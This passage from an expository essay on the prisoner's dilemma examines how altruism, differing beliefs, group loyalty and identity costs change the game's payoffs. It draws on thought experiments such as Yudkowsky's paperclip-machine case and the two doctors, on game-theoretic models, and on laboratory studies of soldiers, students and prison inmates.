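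Yudkowsky chose these numbers to make readers indignant at trading a billion lives for a couple of paperclips. Defecting saves a billion more lives and leaves the machine with two fewer paperclips, so someone who wanted to cooperate for the machine's sake would have to value each paperclip at half a billion lives. The machine also has no feelings, so a betrayal can't make it suffer. Yudkowsky asks readers who pride themselves on cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma whether they would cooperate in this one.

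The people who make this choice could be healthy themselves and acting only to save strangers. Someone might still say that preferring humans to a machine is selfishness on behalf of the species. The machine doesn't care about anybody, so only one side in the example is unselfish in the ordinary sense.

### Two charities and two doctors

In the later examples in *True Prisoner's Dilemma*, an article on the reference site Arbital, both sides are trying to do good. In one, a rich man is considering giving about $10 million each to two charities, one that protects people from malaria and one that protects animals. He made his money by knowingly selling doomed investments to pension funds, and he will spend whatever he doesn't donate on speedboats. He interviews the two directors separately. Each knows something damaging and true about the other charity, and neither has promised to keep quiet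 about it.

If neither director mentions what they know, each charity will get $10.5 million on average. If only one does, that director's charity will get between $14 million and $18 million and the other between $3 million and $5 million. If both do, each will get $8 million on average. The donor is unpredictable enough that neither director can work out afterwards what the other said.

Neither director keeps any of the money, but each does better for their cause by talking, whatever the other does. Using the averages, a director would have to value a dollar given to the other charity at about 85 cents to keep quiet when the other keeps quiet, and at 50 cents to keep quiet when the other talks. But the animal charity's director believes a dollar there prevents thousands of times as much suffering as a dollar spent on malaria, and the malaria charity's director thinks no number of dead chickens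 matters as much as a child's life. Their moral views differ far too much for either to keep quiet.

The two doctors in the same article even share a goal, which is to cure the patients in a village epidemic, but one is convinced that the disease is malaria and the other that it is bird flu. Each has $50,000 to spend with a different supplier. The first doctor's supplier charges $200 for a unit of malaria medicine and $100 for a unit of bird flu medicine, while the second doctor's supplier charges the reverse. Each doctor can therefore buy 250 units of the medicine they believe in or 500 units of the other.

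If each doctor buys the medicine the other believes in, the village gets 500 units of each medicine. If each buys the one they believe in themselves, it gets 250 of each. If both buy malaria medicine, it gets 750 units of that and no bird flu medicine. So for the doctor who believes in malaria medicine, T = 750, R = 500, P = 250 and S = 0. The amounts are the same for the other doctor, counted in bird flu medicine.

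This is a dilemma only if the doctors are confident in their diagnoses. Suppose each unit of the right medicine does the same amount of good, and a doctor thinks the chance of malaria is 60% and the chance of bird flu is 40%. This doctor expects 150 useful units from buying 250 units of malaria medicine and 200 from buying 500 units of bird flu medicine, so the doctor should buy the bird flu medicine. Buying malaria medicine is better only if the doctor is more than two-thirds sure of malaria. Doubt about the diagnosis can therefore remove the dilemma in the same way as concern for the other prisoner.

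A reasonable doctor might become less confident after learning that a colleague disagrees. The article avoids this by having each doctor regard the other as stubborn or foolish. The doctors must believe they have nothing to learn from each other, but they don't have to be selfish.

### Can people who count everyone equally face it?

Moore also reports a stronger claim by the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, who said in 1974 that the dilemma arises even for moral agents who give the other player's preferences the same weight as their own. Moore does not give Watkins's reasons. The claim appears to contradict the result that two such players can't be in a prisoner's dilemma.

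The calculation behind that result assumes that the players agree about the consequences of each choice and measure each other's gains in the same way. The doctors disagree about the consequences, and the brothers who each think prison is harder on the other measure the gains differently. The members of each pair can give everyone equal weight and still rank the outcomes differently. If Watkins had people like them in mind, he was right.

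Equal weights can also turn the dilemma into a game of chicken. Almeida (1999), in *Too Much (And Not Enough) of a Good Thing*, considers players with T = 6, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. If they weigh both payoffs at one half, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each of them, mutual defection is worth 2, and either outcome in which only one defects is worth 3.5. They may both defect by mistake and regret it, but they agree that the best outcomes are those in which only one defects.

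With more people, this kind of failure looks even more like the prisoner's dilemma. Pettit notes that, by most accounts, people who all want the greatest total benefit may each leave a shared task to others because they think contributing would burden them more than it would help. Some writers reply that such people have miscalculated. In either case they share a goal and fail to achieve it, so Watkins's claim holds for them only if "dilemma" means any situation in which well-meaning people get a result they all dislike. The claim is false for a prisoner's dilemma between two people who agree about the facts.

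### Opposite rankings

The examples have very little in common besides the order of the four results. This is how the results look to one of the two players in each case:

| Player | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's martyr | one other person injured | two others injured | one other seriously injured | one other dead |
| Pettit's altruist | the other prisoner goes free | the other serves 1 year | the other serves 3 years | the other serves 4 years |
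| Tilley's Hester | 22 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Parfit's parent | own child is well | own child ill for 1 week | own child ill for 2 weeks | own child ill for 3 weeks |
| The humans | 3 billion lives | 2 billion lives | 1 billion lives | no lives |
| A charity director | about $16 million for the cause | about $10.5 million | about $8 million | about $4 million |
| A doctor | 750 units of the right medicine | 500 units | 250 units | none |

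In each case, when only one player defects, that player gets T and the other gets S, so the players rank those two outcomes in opposite orders. Tilley calls this difference an essential feature of any prisoner's dilemma. Pettit describes the central assumption about motives as divergent goals, which he thinks is realistic because people look after their families, friends, jobs and causes as well as themselves. Almeida adds that pure egoism and pure altruism both give different people different aims. Under egoism, A should benefit A and B should benefit B, and under altruism, A should benefit B and B should benefit A.

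Selfishness is one cause of opposite rankings, and it is the cause in the usual police story. The prosecutor's usual offer would not create a dilemma for Pettit's altruists, who would both keep silent because testifying adds two years to the other's sentence. Pettit and Moore had to change the facts to create one. If Steiner meant only that the usual offer needs prisoners who mostly put themselves first, he was nearly right, although a pair of loyal lawyers would produce the same result. If he meant that any dilemma needs selfish players, the parents and the charity directors are counterexamples. He could count every goal a person has as self-interest, but then a martyr who dies for a comrade would be self-interested too.

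The dilemma can't arise for Hester and Lester when both want the largest total, so Moore overstates the opposite case when he concludes that it can arise whatever the players' objectives. It also doesn't arise for every pair of players who want different things. If a perfect altruist and a completely selfish prisoner get the usual police offer, the altruist keeps silent and serves three years, the selfish prisoner testifies and goes free, and both get the outcome they most wanted.

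## Does caring about each other always leave the players better off?

In the usual police story, two prisoners who care enough about each other both keep silent, and each serves one year instead of two. In some other games, people who care about each other do worse than selfish people would, even though they face no prisoner's dilemma.

### Friends who fail to coordinate

Tilley's Hester and Lester can also play for these sums:

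| | Lester chooses X | Lester chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Hester chooses X** | $9 each | Hester $10, Lester nothing |
| **Hester chooses Y** | Hester nothing, Lester $10 | $9 each |

A selfish Hester chooses X because it pays her $9 instead of nothing if Lester chooses X and $10 instead of $9 if he chooses Y. A selfish Lester also chooses X, so they get $9 each.

Now suppose each values the other's money as much as their own. Hester would then rather match Lester's choice. If he chooses Y, for example, she prefers $9 each to $10 for her and nothing for him. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and neither choice is dominant. Tilley argues that the game may have no solution, because Hester can't decide without predicting Lester's choice, and he can't decide without predicting hers. If their choices don't match, one gets $10 and the other nothing. If each is equally likely to pick X or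 Y, they get $7 each on average.

A little altruism is enough to cause this problem. X stops being dominant once each player values the other's dollar at more than a ninth of their own.

Corts (2006), in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*, draws the same lesson about altruism in general, arguing that altruistic preferences can create coordination problems where selfish people have none. This is an objection to the suggestion from utilitarian ethics that society does better when people try to increase others' welfare as well as their own.

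Hester and Lester could solve their problem with a short conversation, because neither would have a reason to lie or break an agreement. Talking doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, so altruists who can talk to each other have the easier problem.

### Impartial players

Almeida considers people who follow an impartial principle, under which everyone ranks the outcomes the same way and gives each person's interests equal weight. In one of his prisoner's dilemmas, T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0. Two selfish players both defect and get 3 each. Two impartial players face a stag hunt, so they may both cooperate and get 4 each, or both defect and get 3 each. They may also choose differently, so that one gets 5 and the other 0, a smaller total than the selfish players' 6. In this game, only players who care more than 1.5 times as much about the other as about themselves are certain to cooperate.

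He also describes a dilemma for three people. If all three cooperate, each gets 5, and if all three defect, each gets 4. A lone defector gets 6 and leaves the others with 3 each. If two defect, they get 5 each and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose one player is selfish, and therefore defects, while the other two care about each other's payoff as much as their own. If these two both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if they both defect, they get 4 each. If they choose differently, one gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each therefore wants to make the same choice as the other, but they may both cooperate and get only 3 each. Two selfish people in their place would both defect and get 4 each.

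Almeida concludes that how well people do depends on which dilemmas they face, and that impartiality gives no general guarantee. His comparison is strict because it counts the possibility of failure against impartial players, even if they would usually succeed. He also leaves aside rules of reasoning that might help them coordinate.

### A caring prisoner and a selfish one

If a prisoner with an altruism weight of ¾ and a selfish accomplice get the usual police offer, the caring prisoner stays silent and serves three years, while the accomplice testifies and goes free. The same happens when the caring prisoner is a perfect altruist. The caring prisoner serves one year more than if both had testified, and the accomplice serves two years less.

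The caring prisoner prefers this outcome to mutual testimony, with a utility of −3 instead of −3.5, but would much prefer mutual silence, at −1.75. The total time in jail falls from four years to three. In any prisoner's dilemma, a player who gives the other's payoff a weight of no more than 1, and who knows that the other will defect, makes a sacrifice only if the other gains at least as much as the caring player loses. The sacrifice therefore never lowers the total payoff, but the selfish player gets all the benefit.

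Smaller amounts of concern may not change the outcome. If one of Singer's political prisoners gives the other's sentence a weight of 0.2 and knows the other is selfish, confessing is still the best reply. Both confess, and each serves five years.

A prisoner who misjudges the other does worse. Suppose the prisoner with a weight of 0.2 wrongly believes the selfish one is a friend and refuses to confess. That prisoner serves eight years and the other goes free. The first prisoner's utility is −8, compared with −6 if both had confessed, so this prisoner is worse off even after counting the other's freedom as a benefit. A selfish prisoner could not make this mistake, because confessing is a selfish prisoner's best choice whatever the other does.

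### People who can count on being helped

A selfish prisoner testifies whether or not the accomplice cares about him. In other situations, someone may behave worse because they know that another person cares about them.

Suppose a brother can either pay his rent or spend the money on a holiday. If he takes the holiday, his sister can then pay to save him from eviction. Each of them gives the other's payoff a weight of ½:

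| | Sister's payoff | Brother's payoff | Total | Sister's utility | Brother's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **He pays the rent** | 10 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| **He takes the holiday and she rescues him** | 5 | 13 | 18 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| **He takes the holiday and she doesn't** | 10 | 2 | 12 | 11 | 7 |

A selfish sister would not rescue him, so he would pay the rent and each would get 10. Because he knows his caring sister will rescue him, he takes the holiday, although he cares about her too, and their total falls from 20 to 18. Economists call this kind of problem a Samaritan's dilemma.

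If the two care about each other equally, the problem arises only when the weight each puts on the other's payoff is between about 0.45 and 0.6. Below that range, she lets him be evicted, and above it, he cares too much about her money to go. Corts reports more generally that when people care somewhat about others but put themselves first, total welfare can be lower than among selfish people, even without a coordination problem.

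Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruism often makes people exploitable, and that families then behave in ways that leave everybody worse off. For instance, an altruist may do something undesirable now to discourage unwanted behavior later. The sister might lock up her savings so that she can't rescue her brother, who then pays the rent. If locking them up lowers her payoff by 1, she gets 9 and he gets 10, so their utilities are 14 and 14.5. She has avoided a worse result, but both are worse off than if she had been known to be selfish.

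People who would never exploit each other can also end up worse off if they count each other's gains but not each other's costs. In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, Bergstrom (2004) describes Alice and Bob, who could rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. The larger apartment has a study worth $100 to Alice and a lounge worth $100 to Bob. Alice would also pay $50 for Bob to have the lounge, and Bob would pay $50 for Alice to have the study. These benefits seem to add up to $300, which is more than the extra rent. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them, so each loses $25 and has no reason to be glad for the other.

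### Punishing someone you care about

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can follow the strategy that Nash described to Flood and Dresher, cooperating until the other defects and defecting from then on. A selfish player who defects gains T − R at once and loses R − P in every later round. If each round counts for a fraction d of the one before, defecting does not pay as long as

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

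For the police story's payoffs, d must be at least ½. If the players give each other a weight of ¼, d need only be at least 0.29, because each is less tempted to betray the other. Altruism makes this kind of cooperation easier in every two-choice prisoner's dilemma, as long as the altruism is too weak to change how either player ranks the outcomes.

Altruism can leave the players worse off if it changes what happens after cooperation breaks down. Bernheim and Stark point out that when altruists treat each other better without any agreement, losing the agreement is a weaker punishment. "An altruist may well be perceived as a 'softy'", they write, as quoted in Povey (2020), *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*.

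Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, works this out for two people who repeatedly choose how much to give each other. Larger gifts cost more and more to give. Without cooperation, selfish people give nothing, while altruists still give something. Nakao measures utility as a weighted average of the two players' payoffs, so that the value of equal cooperation, R, stays the same as altruism increases. A small increase in altruism then makes cooperation harder to sustain if, and only if,

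(rise in P) / (R − P) > (fall in T) / (T − R).

The left side is the proportion by which the punishment weakens, and the right side is the proportion by which the temptation shrinks.

Altruism weakens the punishment fastest when small gifts cost almost nothing. Suppose the cost of a gift is its size raised to the fourth power. The best gift for both to exchange is about 0.63, which leaves each with 0.47 after costs. Selfish people can sustain this if d is at least 0.25. If each has an altruism weight of only 0.05, both go on giving 0.23 after cooperation breaks down and keep nearly half the benefit of full cooperation, so d must be at least 0.35. The minimum d is highest, at about 0.37, when the weight is near ¼. If the cost instead rises with the square of the gift, altruism always makes cooperation easier.

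Nakao cites two studies of group lending, in which borrowers are responsible for each other's debts. A system that worked well in rural Germany in the late nineteenth century failed in Ireland, and the economic historian Timothy Guinnane suggested that Irish borrowers were too close to one another to penalise defaulters. Ahlin and Townsend found that altruism among borrowers in Thailand was associated with worse repayment. Both findings fit the theory, although close neighbours may hesitate to punish each other for reasons other than altruism, such as fear of a feud.

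In *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, Hwang and Bowles (2012) find a similar conflict without repeated play. Members of a group choose how much to contribute to a shared project, and can then give up some of their own payoff to punish those who gave little. They punish out of anger, but altruism towards low contributors makes them punish less. The contribution needed to escape punishment therefore falls as altruism rises. It is ½(1 − a/λ), where a is the level of altruism, λ (lambda) is the strength of the desire to repay good or bad behaviour in kind, and 1 is a full contribution.

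Over a middle range of altruism, people give just enough to escape punishment. That amount falls as altruism rises, so contributions fall too. If λ is 0.2 and each unit contributed brings every member 0.2, people without altruism contribute 0.5. People with an altruism level of 0.12 contribute only 0.2, the same as selfish people would if nobody punished them. Above that level contributions rise again, because people give out of concern for the group. Altruism does harm over a wider range when people want more strongly to repay bad behaviour.

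The model assumes that altruists are reluctant to punish. Hwang and Bowles cite an experiment in which more altruistic American students spent less on punishment, though the effect was modest. They also acknowledge that altruism could make people angrier at free riders for harming others, which might offset the reluctance.

Povey imagines islanders drinking beer in neighbouring gardens. Each in turn must either walk to the bin with an empty bottle or throw it into someone else's garden. Anyone who throws a bottle can expect others to throw bottles back. More altruistic islanders are less tempted to throw the first bottle, but also less willing to retaliate. They may also mind retaliation less, because they are glad the thrower was spared a walk.

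In *The Limits to Altruism* (2018), Povey calculates that if walks of every length are equally likely, the island is easiest to keep free of litter when people give each other a weight of about 0.42. Nakao found that a medium weight could be the worst. The results differ because Nakao's players punish by withholding gifts, which even slight altruists can't bring themselves to do completely, while slight altruists on Povey's island will still throw bottles at an offender.

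Concern for others can also grow out of cooperation. *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Dynamic Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002) considers players who find defection less attractive the longer they cooperate. Selfish players have no reason to cooperate at any point in a game with a known last round, but players who change in this way may be willing to cooperate even near the end, so the threat to stop cooperating can work from the beginning.

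### The people outside the cells

If the two prisoners are guilty and would commit more crimes, their silence may be bad for the public. The Warring States Project's *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, a web page by a group that studies ancient China, describes two Sicilian brothers who serve two years each if both keep silent and six each if both confess. The page notes that silence returns them to crime as early as possible, and raises the question of whether a bad society that cooperates more than a good one would therefore be better.

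The same problem arises whenever cooperation between two players harms other people. If two shops avoid a price war by keeping their prices high, their customers pay more. Shopkeepers who cared about each other but not about their customers would be more likely to do this.

Suppose that the prisoners in the usual police story also care about their future victims. Each thinks that every year either of them spends in prison protects the public by an amount worth x years of their own freedom. By testifying, A saves one year, adds two years to B's sentence and adds one year to the total. Testifying is therefore A's best choice, whatever B does, if

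1 + x > 2w.

A prisoner with a weight of ¾ on the accomplice keeps silent if x is below ½ and testifies if it is above ½. If x is between ½ and 0.875, both prisoners testify even though both would prefer mutual silence. At x = 0.7, for example, T = −0.15, R = −0.35, P = −0.7 and S = −0.9. So prisoners who escaped the dilemma by caring about each other can end up back in it if they also care about their victims.

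If x is above 0.875, both prisoners testify and are content with the result, because they think the public's safety is worth the extra time in jail. Prisoners who don't care about each other are content to testify if x is above ½. There is no dilemma in either case, because the prisoners think they ought to be in prison.

The calculation assumes that prison prevents crimes, and that the prisoners would otherwise commit them. If the prisoners are innocent, locking them up protects nobody and x is zero. Singer's political prisoners might think their imprisonment harms the public, which makes x negative. If the police gave them the usual offer and x were below −1, each would keep silent for the public's sake, even if neither cared about the other.

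## What does loyalty to a gang or a group do to the payoffs?

A gang member might refuse to testify without caring how long the accomplice spends in jail, because gangs forbid informing. The Warring States Project raises this objection using the example of two Sicilian brothers, Angelo and Benigno. If both stay silent, each serves two years, and if both confess, each serves six. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. The project argues that the Mafia's code of silence would keep both brothers quiet without either "reflecting for a single moment" about the offer. It proposes replacing the rational individual of the usual story with a rational subculture, which it thinks would make the dilemma vanish.

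### Why a gang member might obey the code

The objection leaves open what the code does to the brothers' preferences. People can obey such a code for several reasons, and each reason fails under different conditions:

| Why the prisoner keeps silent | When the same prisoner would testify |
|---|---|
| Testifying would lengthen the accomplice's sentence | Testifying would not hurt the accomplice |
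| Members don't inform, and the prisoner would feel like a traitor | The prisoner doesn't regard the accomplice as a fellow member |
| The prisoner asks what the two of them should do, and silence is one half of the best plan | The prisoner doesn't think of the two of them as a team |
| The gang punishes informers | The gang would never find out |

The project also presents a hypothetical in which Angelo works out that Benigno has already turned the prosecutor down. Prosecutors usually make such offers first to the less important suspect, to convict the more important one. Angelo is the ringleader, so if Benigno had accepted, the prosecutor would not be offering Angelo his freedom. "I spit on their hope," Angelo concludes, and keeps silent.

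Angelo's deduction about the prosecutor is clever, but he refuses to confess because he doesn't want to betray his brother. A selfish Angelo who had worked this out would confess and go free.

### The cost of being an informer

Akerlof and Kranton's *Economics and Identity* (2000) adds a person's sense of self to the utility function. People sort themselves and others into social categories and have norms for how the members of each category should behave. Following these norms confirms a person's sense of who they are, and breaking them makes the person anxious. Identity payoffs are these gains and losses, separate from any material ones.

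Identity differs from altruism. Akerlof and Kranton point out that graduates give to their own universities, while donors who wanted to do the most good would look for the charity that could use their money best.

To apply the idea to the prisoners, suppose that betraying a fellow member feels as bad as spending k extra years in jail. The utilities are then:

| | The other keeps silent | The other testifies |
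|---|---|---|
| **You keep silent** | R | S |
| **You testify** | T − k | P − k |

Silence is the better reply to silence if k is greater than T − R, and the better reply to testimony if k is greater than P − S. Silence is dominant if k is greater than both.

In the usual police story, with sentences of 0, 1, 2 and 3 years, informing saves a prisoner one year whether the accomplice stays silent or testifies. Silence is therefore dominant for anyone who would serve more than one extra year to avoid informing. Such a prisoner keeps silent even if the accomplice is certain to testify.

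Peter Singer's political prisoners face 0 years, 3 months, 5 years and 8 years. Suppose k, the shame of confessing, is as bad as one year in jail. A prisoner who expects the other to refuse will refuse, because three months in jail is better than going free with a year's worth of shame. A prisoner who expects the other to confess will confess, because five years in jail plus a year's worth of shame is better than eight years in jail. Two such prisoners are in a stag hunt. Refusing is dominant only if k is above three years.

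Informing saves Angelo or Benigno either two or four years, depending on what the other does. They can ignore the offer, as the project says they would, only if each would rather serve four extra years than inform. If k is between two and four years, each brother still has to guess what the other will do.

With the abstract payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a k between 1 and 2 produces a game of chicken. If k is smaller than both differences, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and the players like its outcome less than selfish players would. In the police story, two prisoners with a k of half a year both testify, and each serves two years and also feels like a traitor.

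An altruist becomes more reluctant to testify as the harm to B grows, while k stays the same. In the usual police story, a prisoner with an altruism weight of ¼ testifies, but would keep silent if testifying added twenty years to B's sentence instead of two. A prisoner with a k of two years and no concern for B keeps silent in both cases. This prisoner would even refuse to confirm something the police could already prove, although confirming it would shorten their own sentence and leave B's unchanged.

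The table assumes that informing feels equally bad whatever the other prisoner has done. Many people would feel no shame about informing on someone who had informed on them, so for them k reduces T but not P. If k is greater than T − R, they stay silent if their partner does, but they testify if their partner testifies, however large k is, because P is still greater than S. Players like this are called conditional cooperators, and two of them are in a stag hunt. If k is smaller than T − R, they are still in a prisoner's dilemma. The Warring States Project also suggests that trust would be enough to keep the brothers silent, which is true of conditional cooperators if k is large enough.

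### Fear of the gang

The usual police story rules out reprisals, but real gangs do punish informers, and fear of that can keep even a self-interested prisoner silent. If there is a one in ten chance of a reprisal as bad as fifteen years in jail, the risk is as bad as a year and a half in jail on average, which is more than the year that informing takes off his sentence in the police story.

Fear has the same effect on the table as shame, because both lower T and P. Someone who sees only that a prisoner kept silent can't tell which was the reason. But if the police can make informing safe, for example by offering a new name in another country, a frightened prisoner will testify and an ashamed one still won't.

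Akerlof and Kranton make the same distinction. They use "prescriptions" for rules of behaviour that people follow mostly to maintain their idea of themselves. They avoid the word "norms" because economists often use it for rules that people obey to escape punishment.

Fear can't explain every refusal to inform. In 1937, according to the Warring States Project, Soviet jailers brutally interrogated the mathematician Gnedenko for months to make him denounce his colleague Kolmogorov as the leader of a subversive movement. Gnedenko refused, even though his jailers were punishing him for his silence.

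But a person's fear of retaliation may depend on other people's sense of identity. In a model by Akerlof and Kranton, breaking a group's rule also upsets other members by making their own identity feel less secure. An upset member can relieve the feeling by retaliating, but loses something by doing so, and will retaliate if the feeling is worse than the loss.

Suppose that testifying would save A a year in jail but cause shame as bad as half a year in jail. Without a risk of revenge, A testifies. Now suppose that B would feel so betrayed that revenge would be worth the trouble, and that it would be as bad for A as two years in jail. A then keeps silent, mainly out of fear. But the threat is believable only because B cares about the code, since a selfish B would gain nothing from revenge after sentencing.

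In this model, witness protection leads A to testify by making revenge no longer worthwhile for B. A campaign that made members feel more strongly against informing would discourage A from testifying, because it would increase both A's shame and B's desire for revenge.

### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold have studied a different route to cooperation, which they call team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other might do?", then does their part in the pair of choices that is best for both together. In the police story, the two sentences add up to two years if both prisoners keep silent, three if one testifies and four if both do, so two team reasoners would both keep silent.

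Team reasoning can look like altruism, because a prisoner who gives both sentences equal weight would make the same choice as a team reasoner. Its defenders say that it changes how people choose, but not their payoffs. Their favourite example is a game called Hi-Lo, in which each player picks High or Low. The players get 2 each if both pick High, 1 each if both pick Low, and nothing if they differ.

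Almost anyone would pick High, but the choice is surprisingly hard to justify by the usual reasoning. High is the best reply to High, and Low is the best reply to Low, so each player's choice depends on a guess about the other's. Altruism doesn't solve this, because if each player counts the other's payoff as much as their own, the payoffs become 4, 2 and 0, and both picking Low is still an equilibrium. Team reasoners compare the two matching outcomes, see that both picking High is better for the group, and pick High.

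Team reasoning would also help people when altruism or shame has turned their prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In Almeida's game with payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, two impartial players might both defect because each expects the other to. Two team reasoners would both cooperate, because that gives them the largest total, 8.

A team reasoner may be paired with someone who isn't one. Bacharach allowed for this by having the team choose its plan knowing that some members may not follow it. In Almeida's game, if players who don't follow the plan always defect, then cooperating is the better plan only when each player is more than 50% likely to follow it. In the police story, each prisoner who keeps silent takes a year off the pair's total sentence, so silence is the better plan however unreliable the other prisoner is. Sugden is more cautious, and thinks people have reason to do their part only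 if they can be confident that the others will do theirs.

Binmore's answer to Sen would apply here too. If thinking as a team makes a prisoner prefer silence, the payoffs should reflect that preference. Defenders of team reasoning can reply that the payoffs in Hi-Lo already reflect the players' shared goal, yet don't determine which option they should pick. This reply is convincing for Hi-Lo but less so for the police story, where equal concern for both prisoners already makes silence dominant, so no further kind of reasoning is needed to explain why they stay silent.

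### Officers in randomly chosen platoons

Real gangs choose their members, who may have been unusually loyal before they joined. To find out what membership itself does, experimenters need groups that people did not choose.

The Swiss army puts new officers through four weeks of joint training and assigns them to platoons at random. They spend nearly the whole day and most of their free time with their platoon. For *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, Goette, Huffman and Meier (2006) had 116 of these officers play a prisoner's dilemma after three weeks of training. Each officer had 20 points and could either keep them or pass them all to the other player, who would receive double. The payoffs were therefore T = 60, R = 40, P = 20 and S = 0, evenly spaced like the years in the police story.

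The officers knew only which platoon the other player belonged to. When it was their own, 69% cooperated, compared with 50% when it was a different one. The players did not learn the results until Goette and colleagues posted the payments ten days later, when the platoons no longer existed, so fear of reprisal is a poor explanation for the difference.

The officers also expected, on average, that 57% of their own platoon would cooperate, against 41% of another platoon. Once Goette and colleagues took each officer's expectations into account, it made little difference which platoon the other player came from. This is how conditional cooperators would behave if they trusted their comrades more than strangers. If betraying a comrade lowered an officer's payoff by a fixed amount, even officers who expected the other player to defect should have cooperated more with their own platoon. But the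 officers were asked about their expectations only after they had chosen, and some may have given answers that justified their choices.

Another 112 officers watched the game and could take points from the players. They took more from a defector when the victim belonged to their own platoon, but whether the defector belonged to it made no difference. A code of silence is harsher on members who inform than on outsiders, whereas these officers punished both equally for defecting against a comrade. They had also known each other for only three weeks, unlike the members of the Camorra, the Naples mafia, with whom other researchers have run the game.

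### Labels, shared earnings and an audience

A group with no history has much less effect. Charness and Chen's 2020 review, *Social Identity, Group Behavior, and Teams*, describes an experiment that Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini published in 2007. Participants picked yellow or green slips of paper, sat on different sides of the room according to colour, and played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. They knew only whether each partner had picked the same colour.

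The colours alone made no difference. Cooperation was twice as high when the partner had the same colour and group members also shared in each other's earnings. But a share of a partner's earnings gives even a selfish player some reason to cooperate, so we can't attribute the whole increase to loyalty.

In other sessions the players met face to face, sometimes with their own group sitting behind them. Having the group there made them more aggressive towards the visitor from the other group. In *Gender differences in cooperation with group membership* (Charness and Rustichini, 2011), people played the prisoner's dilemma in front of an audience from their own group or the other one. Men cooperated less when their own group was watching, and women cooperated more.

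Loyalty can therefore work against cooperation. If a group expects its members to be tough with outsiders, cooperating with an outsider carries the identity cost k, which lowers R and S by that amount and makes defecting even more attractive. Two rival gang members in separate cells might inform on each other out of loyalty to their own gangs.

Groups can also affect how much people care about each other. Charness and Chen report an experiment by Chen and Li, who sorted people by their taste in paintings and let them solve a problem together online. When participants were better off than their partner, they showed 47% more concern for a partner from their own group than for one from the other group. When they were worse off, they showed 93% less envy toward a partner from their own group.

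### How large is the effect?

*In-group favoritism in cooperation*, a 2014 meta-analysis of many such experiments, puts the overall difference between how people treat their own group and others at 0.32 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. In social dilemmas, the family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, the difference is 0.42, about the size of the gap between the Swiss officers' 69% and 50%. In dictator games, where one person divides some money and the other can do nothing, it is only 0.19.

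Favouritism shrinks when the other person has no choice to make. This makes more sense if people expect members of their own group to cooperate with them than if favouritism comes only from affection or shame. Favouritism was also stronger when both players knew that they shared a group, and when they chose at the same time. Yamagishi and Kiyonari, whose work Charness and Chen review, found that players favoured their own group when both moved together but not when they moved first and the other could respond directly. *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues, 2026) likewise links favouritism to expected cooperation.

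The 2014 analysis attributes the gap to people favouring their own group, not to hostility towards others. But Imagawa and colleagues found that people cooperated less with members of another group than with strangers who belonged to no group.

Favouritism is common but not universal. *Discrimination in the laboratory* (Lane, 2016) combines 441 results from 77 economics studies and finds significant discrimination in only about a third of them. Discrimination was weaker between ethnic groups or nationalities than between groups invented in the laboratory, and strongest between socially or geographically distinct groups. *The Impact of Social Ties on Group Interactions* (Goette, Huffman and Meier, 2012) compared groups based on arbitrary labels with randomly assigned groups whose members had got to know each other, and found stronger favouritism in the groups with real ties.

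More recently, *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* reports favouritism in every country studied, though its size varied a great deal. The odds that someone would choose to help were 4.57 times higher if the other person belonged to their own group, enough to raise a 50% chance to 82%. People who generally cared more about others favoured their own group more than selfish people did. By contrast, *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups*, which had participants in a mentoring programme play a prisoner's dilemma, found that participants did not, on average, favour people from their own centre. 68% made the same choice whichever centre the other person came from, and the rest were evenly divided between favouring their own centre and favouring the other.

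Some people may be less attached to groups than others. In an experiment by Kranton and colleagues that Charness and Chen describe, about a third of the participants treated everyone alike, and these people were also less likely to belong to a political party. But *Ingroup favoritism is not time-stable* (2025) found that neither a person's favouritism nor their general "groupiness" was particularly stable over time. A prisoner's k may therefore depend less on character than on whether the prisoner is thinking about the gang when the prosecutor makes the offer.

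## Are real criminals more selfish players?

A player who cares only about their own winnings defects in a prisoner's dilemma played once. When economists in Germany and Italy had prison inmates play it for small rewards, half or more of the inmates cooperated. It is harder to tell whether inmates are more selfish than other people, because the answer depends on which other people the researchers chose and on how much the players trusted their partners.

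### Women in a German prison

In *Prisoners and their dilemma*, Khadjavi and Lange (2013) compared 90 inmates of the main women's prison in Lower Saxony with 92 female students. The title was part of the attraction. Lange told a reporter that they were already planning research on altruism with prisoners when they noticed that nobody had tried the prisoner's dilemma on prisoners. According to *Study*, a report in the magazine Reason, the inmates played for coffee and cigarettes and the students for an equivalent amount of cash.

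The players chose between two letters and earned points. Two cooperators got 7 each and two defectors got 3 each. If only one player defected, she got 9 and the other got 1. Both altruism thresholds are therefore one third, so a woman who valued her partner's points at more than a third of her own should have cooperated whatever she expected her partner to do.

When both players chose at once, 56% of the inmates and 37% of the students cooperated. At those rates, both players would cooperate in about 30% of randomly matched inmate pairs and 13% of student pairs. Newspapers reported that prisoners betray each other far less than students do. In Public Radio East's *The Prisoner's Dilemma Tests Women In And Out Of Jail* (2013), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo objected that the difference was only just significant at the 10% level. If inmates and students behaved alike, about one comparison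 in ten would still pass this test.

In another version, one woman chose first and her partner saw the choice before making her own. Among the women who chose first, inmates cooperated about as often as before, but the students' rate rose to 63%. Lombrozo notes that the difference between inmates and students disappears when we combine these choices with those from the simultaneous game.

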